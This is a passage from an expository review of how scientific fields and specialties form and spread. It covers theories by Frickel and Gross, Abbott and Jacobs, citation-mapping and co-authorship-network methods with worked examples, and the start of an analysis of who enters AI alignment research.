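Making these adjustments after the fact is risky, because nearly every founder will count as "blocked" if the word can refer to a career, a research programme or a whole field's budget. A proper test would define "blocked" in advance, then compare founders with their early recruits and with eminent critics who never started anything.

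### How new ideas spread through journal articles

Cheng, Smith and colleagues (2023) tested some related claims on a much larger scale in *How New Ideas Diffuse in Science*. They used software to pick out phrases from the titles and abstracts of 38.6 million articles published between 1900 and 2016, and treated each phrase as an idea. They found 56,540 ideas that first appeared in 1993 or later. For each year from an idea's first appearance, they measured who used it and which established ideas appeared alongside it, then counted the articles that used it the next year.

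Their model gives each characteristic a coefficient, b. When a characteristic rises by one standard deviation and everything else in the model stays the same, the expected number of articles changes by a proportion of e^b − 1. For the strongest predictor, b was 0.427, an increase of 53%.

| Characteristic of the new idea | Change in next year's articles |
|---|---|
| Authors keep linking it to the same established ideas | +53% |
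| The established ideas around it are closely related | +25% |
| The established ideas around it are prominent | +15% |
| Its authors are prominent | +5% |
| The same authors keep using it | +2% |
| Its authors have collaborated closely with one another | −15% |

Cheng and colleagues tested Frickel and Gross's prediction that steady advocates help an idea spread and found almost no effect. Prominent authors had a small effect. The results give more support to the proposition about framing, because ideas spread further when authors consistently connected them to what other scientists already knew.

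The largest effect may be partly an artefact, though. The associations of an idea that appears in two articles a year will seem to change almost at random, while those of an idea that appears in 900 will be much steadier. Already popular ideas therefore tend to score higher on consistency, and they are also likely to appear in many articles the next year. The consistency score of "gene ontology", a standard vocabulary for describing what genes do, rose from 0.51 to 0.98 as the idea spread.

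The negative effect of close collaboration has a similar problem. Eleven people wrote the first article on gene ontology, so every possible pair had collaborated. By 2016 the idea had 6,154 authors, who could not all have worked with one another. The model did not control for the number of articles already using an idea that year, so it cannot fully separate the causes of popularity from its effects.

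A phrase can also spread without a field growing around it. The new ideas in the study included "smartphone", "YouTube" and "Hurricane Katrina", which many researchers mention without belonging to any movement. The study defined prominence as a central place in the network of co-authors, so a famous scientist who usually published alone would have scored low. The study is better evidence about how ideas spread than about Frickel and Gross's first proposition, which concerns how movements begin.

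### Comparing movements

In *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, a 2014 interview with Luke Muehlhauser for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Frickel said that the theory was still under development. Other scholars had mostly added to it rather than challenged it, for example by studying the emotions that hold a movement together. He still believed that new ideas are necessary but not sufficient, and that the ideas that win have champions who build networks and alliances.

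Frickel wanted fewer conclusions from single cases and more comparisons between disciplines, countries and kinds of university. He also wanted to know whether intellectual movements come in waves, as political protests do. Social psychology and criminology, for example, both took shape in the 1930s, and universities created degrees in women's studies and African American studies in the 1970s. But he had not found a systematic way to identify movements over long periods. Failed movements are especially hard to identify because they leave fewer journals and societies to count.

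In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, written for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Muehlhauser (2017) examined how several young fields and advocacy movements had grown. He chose them partly for their similarity to AI risk research. He concluded that funders had already tried most of the obvious methods, such as workshops, fellowships, professorships and research centres, and that these often work. He also found that fields differ greatly in who pays for them and in how much of their growth comes from deliberate effort rather than outside events.

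His most detailed case was bioethics. At conferences in the early 1960s, scientists raised concerns about the moral problems that new medicine and biology were creating. American doctors mostly did not want to spend time on those problems, so theologians, philosophers and others took them up, with money from foundations and the government. The Kennedy Institute of Ethics, which opened in 1971, had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. A 1972 survey found no American medical school that required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84% required one in medical ethics or bioethics.

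This fits the division between people who launch a field and people who fill it, since scientists raised the concerns and outsiders built careers on them. It fits less well with a theory that starts from the resistance new fields meet, because on the historian Robert Baker's account, bioethics did best where the established profession resisted least. Baker, whom Muehlhauser quotes, argued that bioethicists succeeded in the United States because organised medicine had abandoned the subject. They had less influence in Europe, where medical societies kept their authority over it.

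Muehlhauser's less successful cases included cryonics, which means freezing dead bodies in the hope of reviving them, and molecular nanotechnology, a proposal to build things atom by atom. Advocates of both appealed to the public before doing much scientific work, and they disparaged researchers in neighbouring fields. Muehlhauser thinks the resulting hostility plausibly stunted both fields' growth. The genetic toxicologists had also sought publicity, but they had decades of laboratory research behind them and offered training to toxicologists. Muehlhauser's brief studies of cryonics and nanotechnology cannot separate the effects of bad diplomacy from those of cryobiologists' and chemists' technical doubts about the proposals.

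## Abbott's account of how disciplines split and why they last

The movements Frickel and Gross describe begin when researchers quarrel with the leaders of their field. Abbott, in *Chaos of Disciplines* (2001), argued that social scientists keep having the same few quarrels, between disciplines and inside small specialties. He tried to explain why they rarely settle these quarrels and, separately, why their disciplines survive.

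### Fractal distinctions

A fractal is a shape whose parts resemble the whole, as each leaf of a fern looks like a small fern. A fractal distinction is a contrast, such as quantitative against qualitative, that reappears inside each of the camps it creates. Abbott (2016), in *Después de Chaos*, a later summary and extension of the argument, applies this contrast twice to methods of social research:

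```
Social research
├─ Quantitative
│  ├─ Quantitative: models that estimate causes
│  └─ Qualitative: clustering and scaling
└─ Qualitative
   ├─ Quantitative: coding and counting cultural material
   └─ Qualitative: interpretive ethnography
```

Clustering falls on the qualitative side of the quantitative camp because it uses numbers mainly to describe.

A fractal distinction uses the same principle at every level. Most classifications change principle between levels, as a library might when it sorts books by subject and then by author. If every camp splits in every round, n rounds produce 2^n positions, so after ten rounds researchers have only two words to describe 1,024 positions.

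Almost anyone can therefore claim either label. After three rounds, researchers in seven of the eight positions have taken the quantitative side at least once, so they can truthfully call themselves quantitative. Researchers in seven positions can likewise call themselves qualitative, and those in six can call themselves both.

Suppose Ana codes interviews and counts the codes, while Ben estimates causal effects from surveys. Both call themselves quantitative, Ana because her closest colleagues are ethnographers. They easily agree that their department should hire another quantitative sociologist. Ana then proposes someone who codes newspaper articles, and Ben objects that this person is qualitative. They disagree about which methods a new colleague should use and what students should learn.

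Abbott thinks the labels are still useful, because two social scientists who have just met can use them to work out how closely related their approaches are, much as distant cousins look for a common ancestor. The labels are also easy to abuse. A researcher can point to a distant common origin to present an opponent's position as a version of their own, or ignore that origin and exaggerate a small difference.

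The positions do not form a scale from most quantitative to most qualitative. Historians traditionally told the story of particular events, while sociologists looked for general causes. Later, some historians adopted causal methods and some sociologists adopted narrative. Each group's methods were then closer to those of most people in the other discipline than to those of most people in its own. Yet both groups stayed in their original disciplines, so a shared method evidently does not decide which discipline people belong to.

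Social scientists also use several contrasts at once. Abbott lists six, including realism versus the view that people construct social facts. Six independent contrasts would allow 2^6 = 64 combinations. But researchers who favour measurement also tend to be realists and to prefer causal analysis to narrative. If all six choices always went together, researchers would use only two of the 64 combinations. Abbott therefore values work that departs from the usual combinations, such as John Mohr's use of formal measurement to study cultural symbols.

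### How the winners take up the losers' topics

Abbott uses these contrasts to explain how disciplines change when one camp defeats another. He describes a cycle that often takes about one academic generation. It starts when a few researchers break with the accepted approach and do interesting, unconventional work. Their successors write systematic treatises and train graduate students. By then the group has used up the evidence that suits its approach best. Cautious recruits apply the approach mechanically to new data, while bolder ones try it on harder cases, adding variables and relaxing assumptions until it loses its original clarity.

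The defeated camp's topics still need explaining, so the winners take them up, usually under new names. Some winners then do roughly what the losers used to do, though they still consider themselves part of the winning camp. Young researchers who need to make a name for themselves can attack the winners from the other side, and the cycle begins again. This would explain why social scientists so often announce that they are "bringing back" a neglected subject that older colleagues remember.

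Abbott's main short example is the dispute in American sociology between consensus and conflict theories. Consensus theorists explained social order by shared norms, while conflict theorists explained society by struggles between groups. The conflict theorists won in the 1970s. After that, their most important opponents were economists, whose rational-choice theory explains society by individuals pursuing their own interests. Many economists regarded institutions as a by-product of individual behaviour in markets.

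Conflict theorists could dismiss the concept of an institution as an unthinking belief in stability while they were arguing against consensus theory. When they argued against economists, they had to defend their old opponents' view that stable institutions exist and matter. Abbott concludes that conflict theory had become the consensus side of a wider dispute, even though its supporters had beaten the consensus theorists in sociology.

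Abbott expects such cycles mainly when resources are scarce, because in good times each camp can grow without taking over another's subject. This example only partly fits that expectation. The revolt against the old sociology came mostly during a boom. Convert and Heilbron (2007), in *Where Did the New Economic Sociology Come From?*, report that American universities awarded 150 doctorates in sociology in 1960 and 734 in 1976. The later contest with economics fits better. The number of sociology doctorates fell to around 500 by the mid-1980s, and the number of undergraduates majoring in the subject fell from 36,000 in 1974 to 12,000 in 1985. Meanwhile, economics was expanding and became sociology's main competitor for students and research money.

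Convert and Heilbron take up Abbott's point that steady specialisation cannot explain why researchers keep reinventing old subjects. Their case is economic sociology, which Max Weber, Émile Durkheim and others helped define around 1900 and later sociologists gradually neglected. In the second half of the 1980s, American sociologists revived the name and brought together network analysts and researchers who studied institutions, two groups that had rarely cited each other. Nearly half of the 31 key authors had direct or indirect links to Harrison White, who had doctorates in theoretical physics and sociology.

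Economic sociology illustrates rediscovery well, but not the splitting of a winning camp, since its founders brought separate groups together under one label. Convert and Heilbron attribute much of its revival to support from the Russell Sage Foundation, the growth of business schools and the threat from economics. Abbott's cycle may explain why an old idea was available to revive, but it does less to explain why sociologists revived it when they did.

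Some camps never return to more moderate positions. In Abbott's account, labelling theorists, who explain deviance partly by how others classify a person, gradually accepted ideas from other approaches, while sociologists of science kept splitting into smaller and more extreme groups. This splitting may help explain why Chubin found the sociology of science literature on specialties so fragmented.

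### Whether the fractal pattern can fail

The pattern is suspiciously easy to find, because in almost any group of researchers some use more numbers than others. An analyst who looks for a quantitative side and a qualitative side will usually find both. Abbott's account of change is also flexible, since it allows a winning camp either to become more eclectic or to break into sects.

A fair test of Abbott's theory would need readers who did not know it. They could list the disputes within quantitative sociology over twenty years and record what each was about. The theory implies that many of these disputes would repeat the contrast between quantitative and qualitative sociologists, for instance by setting measurement against interpretation. If nearly all the disputes concerned something else, such as which social problems deserved attention, the theory would be wrong about that field.

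Jerry Jacobs's *In Defense of Disciplines* (2013) provides some evidence that fields also divide by subject. The American Sociological Association lets members form a specialised section if 200 of them support it, and it had 53 sections when Jacobs was writing. The newest covered disability, evolution and biology, and the body. Jacobs therefore emphasises the search for new topics and techniques, driven by competition for students and grants. He considers this compatible with Abbott's theory, but warns that readers may wrongly take the fractal pattern to mean that academics keep returning to the same ideas without making progress. The theory could still be right about disputes within each section, so the number of sections limits its scope but does not refute it.

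Job markets can also split a field. According to a review of Jacobs's book by the Wabash Center, an organisation for teachers of theology and religion, pressure from employers makes applied subjects such as business far more likely than liberal arts disciplines to break into subspecialties. For example, an employer who wants graduates trained in hospital finance can create demand for a new degree without any dispute over method.

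*The Variety of Sociological Explaining and the (In-)Evitability of Eclecticism*, a German article on Abbott's work, concludes that attempts to unify sociology are bound to fail and that sociologists should be more relaxed about having several perspectives. Abbott had already given a reason to expect such attempts to fail in *Methods of Discovery* (2004). He argued that supporters of each major method can make a devastating criticism of every other method, so the criticisms form a cycle and no method wins permanently.

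Abbott does not expect the same cycle in the laboratory sciences. In his 2016 account, biology grew by ordinary differentiation. Biologists divided into geneticists, ecologists and others, and geneticists then divided further, but each division stayed within biology and did not recreate a rival discipline inside it. Such growth requires a steady supply of money. He also argues that natural scientists can fit narrower theories inside more general ones, whereas social scientists' most general starting points, such as the individual or the group, cannot absorb or eliminate each other.

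The exemption usefully shows that the pattern does not apply to everything, but it is probably too simple. Physicists distinguish theorists from experimenters, and some theorists work much more closely with data than others, which looks like the same contrast repeated. Laboratory science may be distinguished more by its ability to settle some disputes for good than by a lack of fractal distinctions. After measurements favoured inflation over cosmic strings, for example, the winners did not have to adopt the losers' theory under another name.

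### Hiring and degrees

Abbott explains why disciplines last by their "dual institutionalization", not by fractals. An American sociology department belongs both to its university and to sociology as a national discipline. Disciplines organise the job market in which professors move between universities, and they also divide up the work inside each university. The seminar notes *Andrew Abbott, "The Context of Disciplines"* (2014) summarise the chapter in which he makes this argument.

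Departments also offer majors, the main subjects American undergraduates study for their degrees. Students who major in sociology give the university a reason to employ sociologists, which helps sustain the circle in which departments hire people with degrees in their own discipline.

A single university would find it hard to leave this system. Suppose 200 universities each have an economics department with 20 posts, and an economist holds a post for 25 years on average. These departments together have 160 openings a year. If one university replaces economics with a department of water studies that also has 20 posts, specialists in water studies will have fewer than one opening a year. Its graduates will mostly have to apply to departments of economics, engineering or geography, which prefer candidates trained in their own disciplines. Every university might be better off if all changed at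 once, but the first to change would face most of the difficulties.

A university can close one department fairly safely, but Abbott argues that it has no model for governing itself without departments. He traces the American system to particular conditions, including many independent universities and very rapid academic hiring while the disciplines were forming.

This arrangement lets researchers change what they study without endangering the discipline. Economists took up subjects that had belonged to psychologists, and much of psychology moved towards biology, but both disciplines kept their departments. Hammarfelt cites Danziger's similar point that psychologists found it much easier to bring subjects such as personality and motivation into their institutions than to combine them intellectually with the rest of the discipline.

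A discipline does not need dual institutionalization, however. In Wundt's time, German universities organized physiology and philosophy around individual chairs rather than American-style departments and majors, and both disciplines lasted. Abbott later offered an explanation that would apply more widely, which is that scholars have far too much to read and form disciplines to agree on a manageable list of works everyone should know. The two explanations are compatible, because scholars could want a discipline for its shared reading list, and control over hiring and degrees could then make it hard to remove.

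### Fields built around a problem

Some fields, such as AIDS research or AI alignment, form around a problem that no single discipline covers. Abbott expects such fields to be plentiful but short-lived. A pressing problem attracts money and people from several disciplines, but problems "have their own life cycle" (quoted in the seminar notes). Researchers may solve the problem, or funders may move on to another. A discipline is broader than any of its problems, so its members can change topic and keep their posts. People who work on the problem usually depend on posts in disciplines, and they train their students to compete for them.

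Jacobs supports the first half of this claim. Large American research universities often have more interdisciplinary centres than departments. He also shows that a field can become well established without becoming a discipline. Translational science, which tries to turn laboratory findings into treatments, had journals, societies and, at the University of Pennsylvania, a new $370 million research complex for more than 800 investigators. But Jacobs found no doctoral programmes, departments or undergraduate degrees in the subject.

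The claim that problem-based fields are short-lived is harder to test, because today's disciplines, like Mullins's famous groups, are the ones that survived. A fair comparison would take problem-based fields and disciplinary specialties that started in the same decade and track how long they lasted. Specialties can disappear too, as invariant theory nearly did within mathematics.

Several cases suggest that problem-based fields can last if their members can find jobs. When Jacobs wrote, demography, the study of population, had journals and meetings but no undergraduate degrees or separate departments in the United States. The field lasted because demographers took posts in sociology and other disciplines, or in government agencies. Schools of education have studied teaching for about a century without solving its problems, so an unsolved problem can apparently support a field for a long time.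 American studies brought together literature, history and other subjects, and in the late 1960s and 1970s a new generation rejected its founders' approach without abandoning the field.

### Fields that gained departments

Computer science is a stronger counterexample to the idea that hiring stays with the established disciplines. It is much younger than physics or history, yet by Jacobs's count 601 American colleges and universities offered a bachelor's degree in it by 2009. Psychology had earlier separated from philosophy, and Hammarfelt describes library and information science as a mixture of fields that gradually became a discipline. These cases refute a strict claim that new fields cannot get their own departments. They weaken Abbott's claim about the system less, because each new discipline adopted the same arrangement of degrees and posts.

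Many successful fields gain degree programs but not full control of hiring. Jacobs checked the websites of 383 American colleges and universities for separate departments in five subjects. The table shows the approximate share of the 383 that had each department.

| Subject | Offers a degree | Has a separate department |
|---|---|---|
| Sociology | 80% | 50% |
| Physics | 70% | 45% |
| French | 49% | 8% |
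| Anthropology | 47% | 35% |
| Biochemistry | 38% | 8% |

Abbott's account, in which each discipline has its own degree and department, fits large research universities better than small colleges. Biochemistry combines two older disciplines and is scientifically well established, but biochemists usually share a department with chemists or biologists, who have a say in appointments. Physics is a very old discipline, yet more than a third of the colleges that offered a degree in it had no separate physics department.

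The system may also have been stable for less time than the names of the disciplines suggest. In 1936, nearly half of the sociology departments that Jacobs examined had only one professor, who had to teach the whole subject and could hardly have specialised. Jacobs dates disciplines in their present form only from the end of the Second World War.

Jacobs's most useful addition to the accounts of Abbott and of Frickel and Gross is undergraduate demand. A movement can win over professors and funders and still fail to become a discipline if too few students want the degree. Established disciplines face the same pressure. Despite the high standing of physics, fewer American colleges offered degrees in it when Jacobs wrote than thirty years earlier. Abbott noted in 2016 that American universities were increasingly placing professors according to demand for degrees. If that continues, students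 may do more than any interdisciplinary movement to change which disciplines have departments.

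## Detecting a new specialty from publications and networks

A specialty can go for decades without its own departments or degrees, so analysts look for young specialties in publication patterns, such as papers that cite the same earlier work or authors who write together. They usually first find a topic, meaning a subject that a set of papers shares, and then have to determine whether the people writing about it form a community that follows one another's work.

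Topics and specialties do not always coincide. Physicists who studied river ice after a flood and then returned to their previous fields would leave a clear group of papers on one topic, but no specialty. X-ray crystallographers formed a specialty although their papers covered subjects as different as metals and wool.

### What each method counts

Direct citation links a paper to the earlier papers in its reference list. The method is simple, but two papers on the same problem that appear in the same month rarely cite each other.

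Bibliographic coupling, which M. M. Kessler described in 1963, links two papers that cite the same earlier work. Analysts can use it as soon as the papers come out, but the link never changes, because authors do not revise their published reference lists. Small (1973), in *Co-citation in the scientific literature*, proposed co-citation, which instead links two earlier papers by the number of later papers that cite them both. This link can strengthen or weaken as researchers change their minds about which work belongs together. Co-citation takes longer to become useful, however, because even an important paper usually needs two or three years to attract many citations.

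Garfield, Malin and Small, in *Citation Data as Science Indicators* (1978), compared a citation to naming somebody in a survey of social ties. They warned that two papers can be linked in any of these three ways even if their authors have never been in contact. At the time, nobody knew how closely groups of papers matched groups of people.

Co-authorship is better evidence of contact, but it misses teaching and conversation, and it works badly in fields such as philosophy, where people often write alone.

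Shared vocabulary can help detect a specialty without citation data, but it can mislead. "Plasma" means an ionised gas to a physicist and part of the blood to a doctor, so a count of shared words would link unrelated papers. One subject can also have several names. The founders of genetic toxicology used three, depending on their audience, and a count of words might have split their field into three small topics.

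### A worked example of co-citation

Suppose papers A, B and C are about how river ice breaks up, D and E are about how rivers carry sand, and F describes a statistical method that both groups use. Eight later papers cite them as follows.

| Later paper | Cites |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, F |
| 2 | A, B, C |
| 3 | A, C, F |
| 4 | B, C, F |
| 5 | D, E, F |
| 6 | D, E, F |
| 7 | D, E |
| 8 | F |

Papers 1 and 2 cite both A and B, so the co-citation count for A and B is 2. A and F also have a count of 2, from papers 1 and 3. But F has six citations in all, so it will turn up beside almost anything. To allow for this, divide the count by the square root of the product of the two citation totals:

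strength = co-citations ÷ √(citations of one × citations of the other).

A and B have three citations each, so their strength is 2/√(3 × 3) = 0.67. For A and F it is 2/√(3 × 6) = 0.47.

| Pairs | Co-citations | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| D and E | 3 | 1.00 |
| A and B, A and C, B and C | 2 | 0.67 |
| F and any other paper | 2 | 0.47 |
| All other pairs | 0 | 0 |

If an analyst joins every pair of papers with at least two co-citations, all six end up in one cluster because F links them. Joining pairs with a strength of at least 0.5 instead produces a cluster of A, B and C, a cluster of D and E, and F on its own. A threshold of 0.7 would also split up the ice papers, so the apparent number of specialties depends partly on the threshold.

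The same thing happened on a much larger scale when Small and Belver Griffith mapped the natural sciences. According to *Mapping the Structure of Science*, a chapter of Eugene Garfield's 1979 book on citation indexing, they started with 1,832 papers that had each been cited at least ten times in the first quarter of 1972. When they joined papers with three or more co-citations, 801 fell into a single biomedical cluster. Twenty-nine of these were methods papers, including O. H. Lowry's on measuring proteins. After Small and Griffith removed the 29 and raised the threshold to four co-citations, the rest split into 74 clusters, each about as narrow as a specialty. Small later accounted for citation totals with a slightly different ratio from the one above.

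Citation thresholds can also hide whole fields. Mathematicians cited fewer than ten papers per article at the time, compared with about 20 in chemical physics, so few mathematics papers reached ten citations. The resulting map linked computer science to biomedicine and chemistry but not to mathematics.

### Sorting papers with language models

A language model can sort papers without citations or a fixed list of words. An analyst can give the model a definition of the field and ask whether each abstract fits it. Alternatively, the model can turn each abstract into a list of numbers, and the analyst can group papers with similar numbers. Some models that produce these numbers learn from citation data which papers belong together, so their agreement with a citation map is not independent evidence that the map is right.

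Models were already good at simple labelling several years ago. Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023), in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, found that ChatGPT's accuracy on tweets and news articles was about 25 percentage points higher than that of paid online workers. But a model with high accuracy can give a poor count of a small field. Suppose 500 of 100,000 papers belong to a specialty, and a model finds 450 of them but wrongly includes 1% of the others, which is 995 papers. It classifies about 99% of all the papers correctly, yet more than two thirds of the papers it assigns to the specialty do not belong there.

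Analysts therefore need to report two figures, the share of the specialty's papers that the model finds and the share of its selections that are right. They also need people to label a sample by hand, and experts may disagree about where a young field ends. This disagreement matters for counts of AI safety papers because the field's boundary is unusually unclear. Even perfect labels would only identify the papers on a topic and would not show whether their authors read one another's work.

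### Bursts and clusters that persist

A burst is a period when a term becomes much more common than usual. In 2002 the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg published a method for separating bursts from ordinary variation. It compares two explanations of the data, a normal rate and a higher burst rate, and penalizes switching to the higher rate so that small fluctuations do not count as bursts.

Suppose a term normally appears in 1% of papers, the burst rate is 2%, and a field publishes n papers in a year, of which r use the term. The evidence for a burst that year is

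r × ln(0.02/0.01) + (n − r) × ln(0.98/0.99).

In a year with 1,000 papers, 16 uses of the term give a score of 1.1 and 25 uses give 7.4. If the penalty for switching is 3, a single year with 16 uses does not count as a burst, but three such years in a row do, as does one year with 25. The method detects sudden changes well, but a burst may mean only that researchers have renamed an old subject. News events can also cause bursts, as when "Hurricane Katrina" suddenly appeared in journal articles.

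Clusters change more slowly, and analysts can follow them by finding papers that appear in the same cluster two years running. According to Garfield and colleagues, a cluster typically begins with one to three papers that authors often cite together, and several times as many join the next year. They also tracked 31 established clusters from 1970 to 1973. On average, about 55% of the papers in a cluster remained from one year to the next, and papers tended to enter and leave in groups. In about a third of the clusters, all but one or two of the papers had gone by the fourth year.

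When all the papers in a cluster have been replaced, it is hard to say whether the cluster still represents the same specialty. In research on collagen, the main protein of connective tissue, the 1970 and 1973 clusters had no papers in common. Between those years biologists had discovered procollagen, the molecule from which cells make collagen, and had turned from studying the protein's structure to studying how cells produce it. But Paul Bornstein had papers in both clusters. Evidently, all of a specialty's leading papers can change while some of its leading people remain, so analysts should track authors as well as papers.

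### When most authors become connected

Bettencourt and Kaiser (2015), in *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition*, followed authors in nine fields. They drew a network for each, with a link between any two people who had written a paper together, and found that the number of links grew according to a densification law:

E = A × N^α.

Here N is the number of authors, E is the number of links, and A and α are constants for each field. Each link joins two authors, so the average author has 2E/N collaborators, which equals 2A × N^(α − 1). As the field grows, this average stays the same if α is 1 and rises if α is above 1. In research on cosmological inflation, where A is 0.09 and α is 1.38, the formula gives about 1.0 collaborators per author for a field of 100 authors and 2.5 for a field of 1,000.

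As the average rises, separate teams join up. A connected component is a set of authors in which a chain of co-authors joins any two people. Suppose 100 authors work in 20 teams of five, and everyone has written with everyone else in their own team. The network has 200 links, but the largest component contains only 5% of the authors. If one member of each team then writes a paper with one member of the next team in line, the number of links rises by less than 10%, but the 19 new links join all 100 authors into one component.

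Bettencourt and Kaiser found a transition of this kind in all nine fields. For each field, the table gives the number of authors and the measured average number of collaborators at the transition.

| Field | Total authors | α | Authors at transition | Collaborators at transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H5N1 influenza | 66,629 | 1.05 | 18 | 3.67 |
| Scrapie and prions | 14,620 | 1.12 | 61 | 2.03 |
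| Carbon nanotubes | 4,190 | 1.17 | 157 | 4.01 |
| Cosmic strings | 2,292 | 1.21 | 228 | 2.16 |
| Quantum computing | 7,518 | 1.22 | 171 | 2.85 |
| Sustainability science | 36,984 | 1.27 | 6,285 | 3.05 |
| String theory | 25,022 | 1.36 | 915 | 2.00 |
| Nanotechnology | 333,990 | 1.36 | 1,460 | 3.72 |
| Cosmological inflation | 3,410 | 1.38 | 114 | 1.65 |

Most of the fields were still below a tenth of their later size at the transition, so the transition might give policymakers an early sign that a topic has become a field. Growth curves are much less useful for this because they look different in every field. However, Bettencourt and Kaiser studied fields that were already well known, so they could not show how many topics become connected at 100 authors and then disappear.

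They also argued that the transition follows the same mathematics everywhere, as different liquids boil at different temperatures but in the same way. Let k be the average number of collaborators and k_c its value at the transition. Just after the transition, the share of authors in the largest component should rise roughly in proportion to

(k/k_c − 1)^0.5.

The best-fitting exponents implied a network like the imaginary one above, with tight teams joined in chains. This is suggestive, but the data near the transition were limited and noisy for most of the fields, and the earlier study of co-authorship in 50 topics found a similar sequence in fewer than half of them.

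Team size is another complication. A paper with three authors creates three links, while one with ten creates 45. If teams grow over the years, α can exceed 1 even if different teams never work together. Using the largest component avoids part of this problem, because big teams that share no members remain separate. But the 18 authors at the influenza transition could be just a few laboratory teams with one or two members in common.

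### Cold fusion

In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature in a tabletop apparatus. Many laboratories tried to repeat the experiment, and most found nothing. Bettencourt, Kaiser and Jasleen Kaur included cold fusion in a 2009 study of collaboration. It was the only field whose exponent was consistent with 1, meaning that the average number of collaborators did not rise as the field grew. *Scale-free identity* (2024) points out that it was also the only field in the study that mainstream scientists regarded as pathological.

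A likely reason is that teams had little to share. Bettencourt and Kaiser think a field forms when people have questions, concepts and methods in common, and a method that fails in other people's laboratories gives teams little reason to work together. Mainstream hostility may also have reduced collaboration by making scientists reluctant to put their names on a cold fusion paper.

The contrast does not show that densification predicts which fields will last. Research on cosmic strings, with an exponent of 1.21, became connected but later declined, while cold-fusion researchers have held international conferences since 1990. An exponent above 1 is probably better evidence that teams can use one another's work than that the field will still be active in 30 years. Even this conclusion is tentative, because only one field failed to densify.

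### Do clusters match real communities?

To check the collagen clusters, Small wrote to 24 collagen researchers late in 1974 without telling them about his analysis, and 11 answered in full. Ten said that the field had gone through a major change in the previous five years, and nine gave the procollagen work as a reason. Of the nine papers that at least two respondents named as the first reports of important advances, eight were in the clusters. The ninth, on inherited defects, had enough citations in 1973 but too few co-citations to be included.

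The match is impressive, but Small chose people who had cited at least one paper in the 1973 cluster, so they were likely to think those papers important. He also used the survey to test whether the clusters captured the subject's recent history, and did not ask whether the researchers knew one another.

In 1977, Mullins and colleagues compared co-citation clusters in biology with ties among the scientists and found that the citation networks were associated with social networks. *The cognitive structure of cocitation clusters associated with scientific specialties* (1986) returns to two groups from their 1977 and 1980 studies, one working on the Australia antigen (a protein of the hepatitis B virus) and the other on L-dopa (a drug for Parkinson's disease). It describes both groups as elite communities, which limits what the finding can show, because scientists who write a subject's most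 cited papers have many chances to meet, whereas the hundreds who cite them may have few.

White, Barboni and Sullivan (1977), in *Co-Citation Analyses of Science*, used data on physicists who studied the weak interaction, one of the fundamental forces, to examine three claims made for the method. The claims were that clusters reflect a specialty's ideas, that the authors who cite a cluster's papers are the specialty's current members, and that growth in the cluster measures growth in the specialty. The second claim seems doubtful, because people can cite two famous papers in an introduction and never work on the subject. Cluster growth can also be misleading, because if authors everywhere start writing longer reference lists, more papers will pass a fixed threshold even in a specialty that has stopped growing.

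### Edge's objection

In 1979 David Edge, who co-wrote the study of British radio astronomers, objected that citations record only formal communication. Scientists also learn from visits, conversations and unpublished drafts, which often don't show up in reference lists. Harry Collins's study of laser builders supports his objection, since a citation search missed most of their laboratories.

The biologists Michael and Barbara MacRoberts then showed that reference lists are incomplete even as a record of published influences. *Quantitative measures of communication in science* (1986) reports that very little influence appears in reference lists. According to Nicolaisen's *Citation Analysis*, the MacRobertses read 15 papers on the history of genetics and estimated that covering the influences visible in the text would take at least 719 references. The papers contained 216, or 30% of that number.

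Authors also cite works they may not have read. Nicolaisen describes a study of 148 papers that cited both a 1975 textbook and an article whose title the textbook had got wrong. Of the citing authors, 23% repeated the mistake, so some had probably copied the reference. Copying can create many co-citations that reflect only one person's judgement.

Small and others replied that citations can be reliable in large numbers even if individual reference lists are not. This is a good answer to random omissions, because if each author forgets different papers, the most important ones will still be cited most. It is a much weaker answer to Edge, because adding more reference lists does not recover a kind of communication that nearly all of them leave out. Citation maps are therefore safest for showing which ideas researchers publicly connect. Showing that a community exists takes other evidence, such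 as interviews, records of who trained whom, or lists of who attended which meetings.

### Comparing methods and predicting topics

Studies comparing the citation methods have produced conflicting results about which is best. Boyack and Klavans (2010), in *Co-citation Analysis, Bibliographic Coupling, and Direct Citation*, tried all three on about two million biomedical articles. Bibliographic coupling did slightly better than co-citation, and direct citation did much worse. In 2017 the same researchers reported in *Which Type of Citation Analysis Generates the Most Accurate Taxonomy of Scientific and Technical Knowledge?* that direct citation was the most accurate. The first study covered only five years of articles, which left few direct citations among them. The second judged each method by how well its clusters kept together the works cited by articles with at least 100 references, a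 standard that itself depends on citations.

Expert judgement offers a more independent check. *Clustering Scientific Publications Based on Citation Relations* (2015) compared ways of dividing a citation network into clusters and included an expert assessment of the results for scientometrics, the statistical study of science. No method was best in every respect, since improving one desirable property, such as similar cluster sizes, could worsen another. There may also be no single correct map for experts to recognise. ISKO's encyclopedia article *citation analysis* argues that citation maps show the social organisation of research while traditional classifications show its intellectual organisation, so the two will never match completely.

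In 1978, Garfield and colleagues thought they could not predict sudden changes in specialties. Researchers now have far more data. Gu and Krenn (2025), in *Forecasting High-Impact Research Topics via Machine Learning on Evolving Knowledge Graphs*, built a network of concepts from more than 21 million papers and trained a model to predict which pairs of concepts that nobody had yet combined would become highly cited. In most of their tests, the model would rank a randomly chosen pair that became highly cited above a randomly chosen pair that did not more than 90% of the time. Because few pairs become highly cited, many of those ranked near the top could still fail to do so. Even a correct forecast would identify only a topic, which researchers can take up without forming a community.

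## Who enters AI alignment, compared with what the theories predict

Publication records can show that a subject is growing, but they show little about who is entering it or why. Each theory of how scientists move between fields implies a different answer for AI alignment.

| Theory | Who should enter | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Role hybridization | People from more prestigious fields with fewer openings, who keep their old methods | Entrants mostly adopt the methods already in use |
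| Crowding | People with poor job prospects in their own field | Entrants had good prospects, or had never looked for a post there |
| Scientific capital | People whose reputation counts in the new field | Entrants have no reputation, or employers ignore it |
| Theory groups and movements | People who already know members | Entrants knew nobody before they applied |

More than one theory can predict the same move, since a physicist with no hope of a permanent post may also have a friend at Anthropic. Most of the evidence also comes from training programmes, which have an interest in looking successful, while people who go straight into a company's safety team leave hardly any public record.

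### How many people work on AI safety

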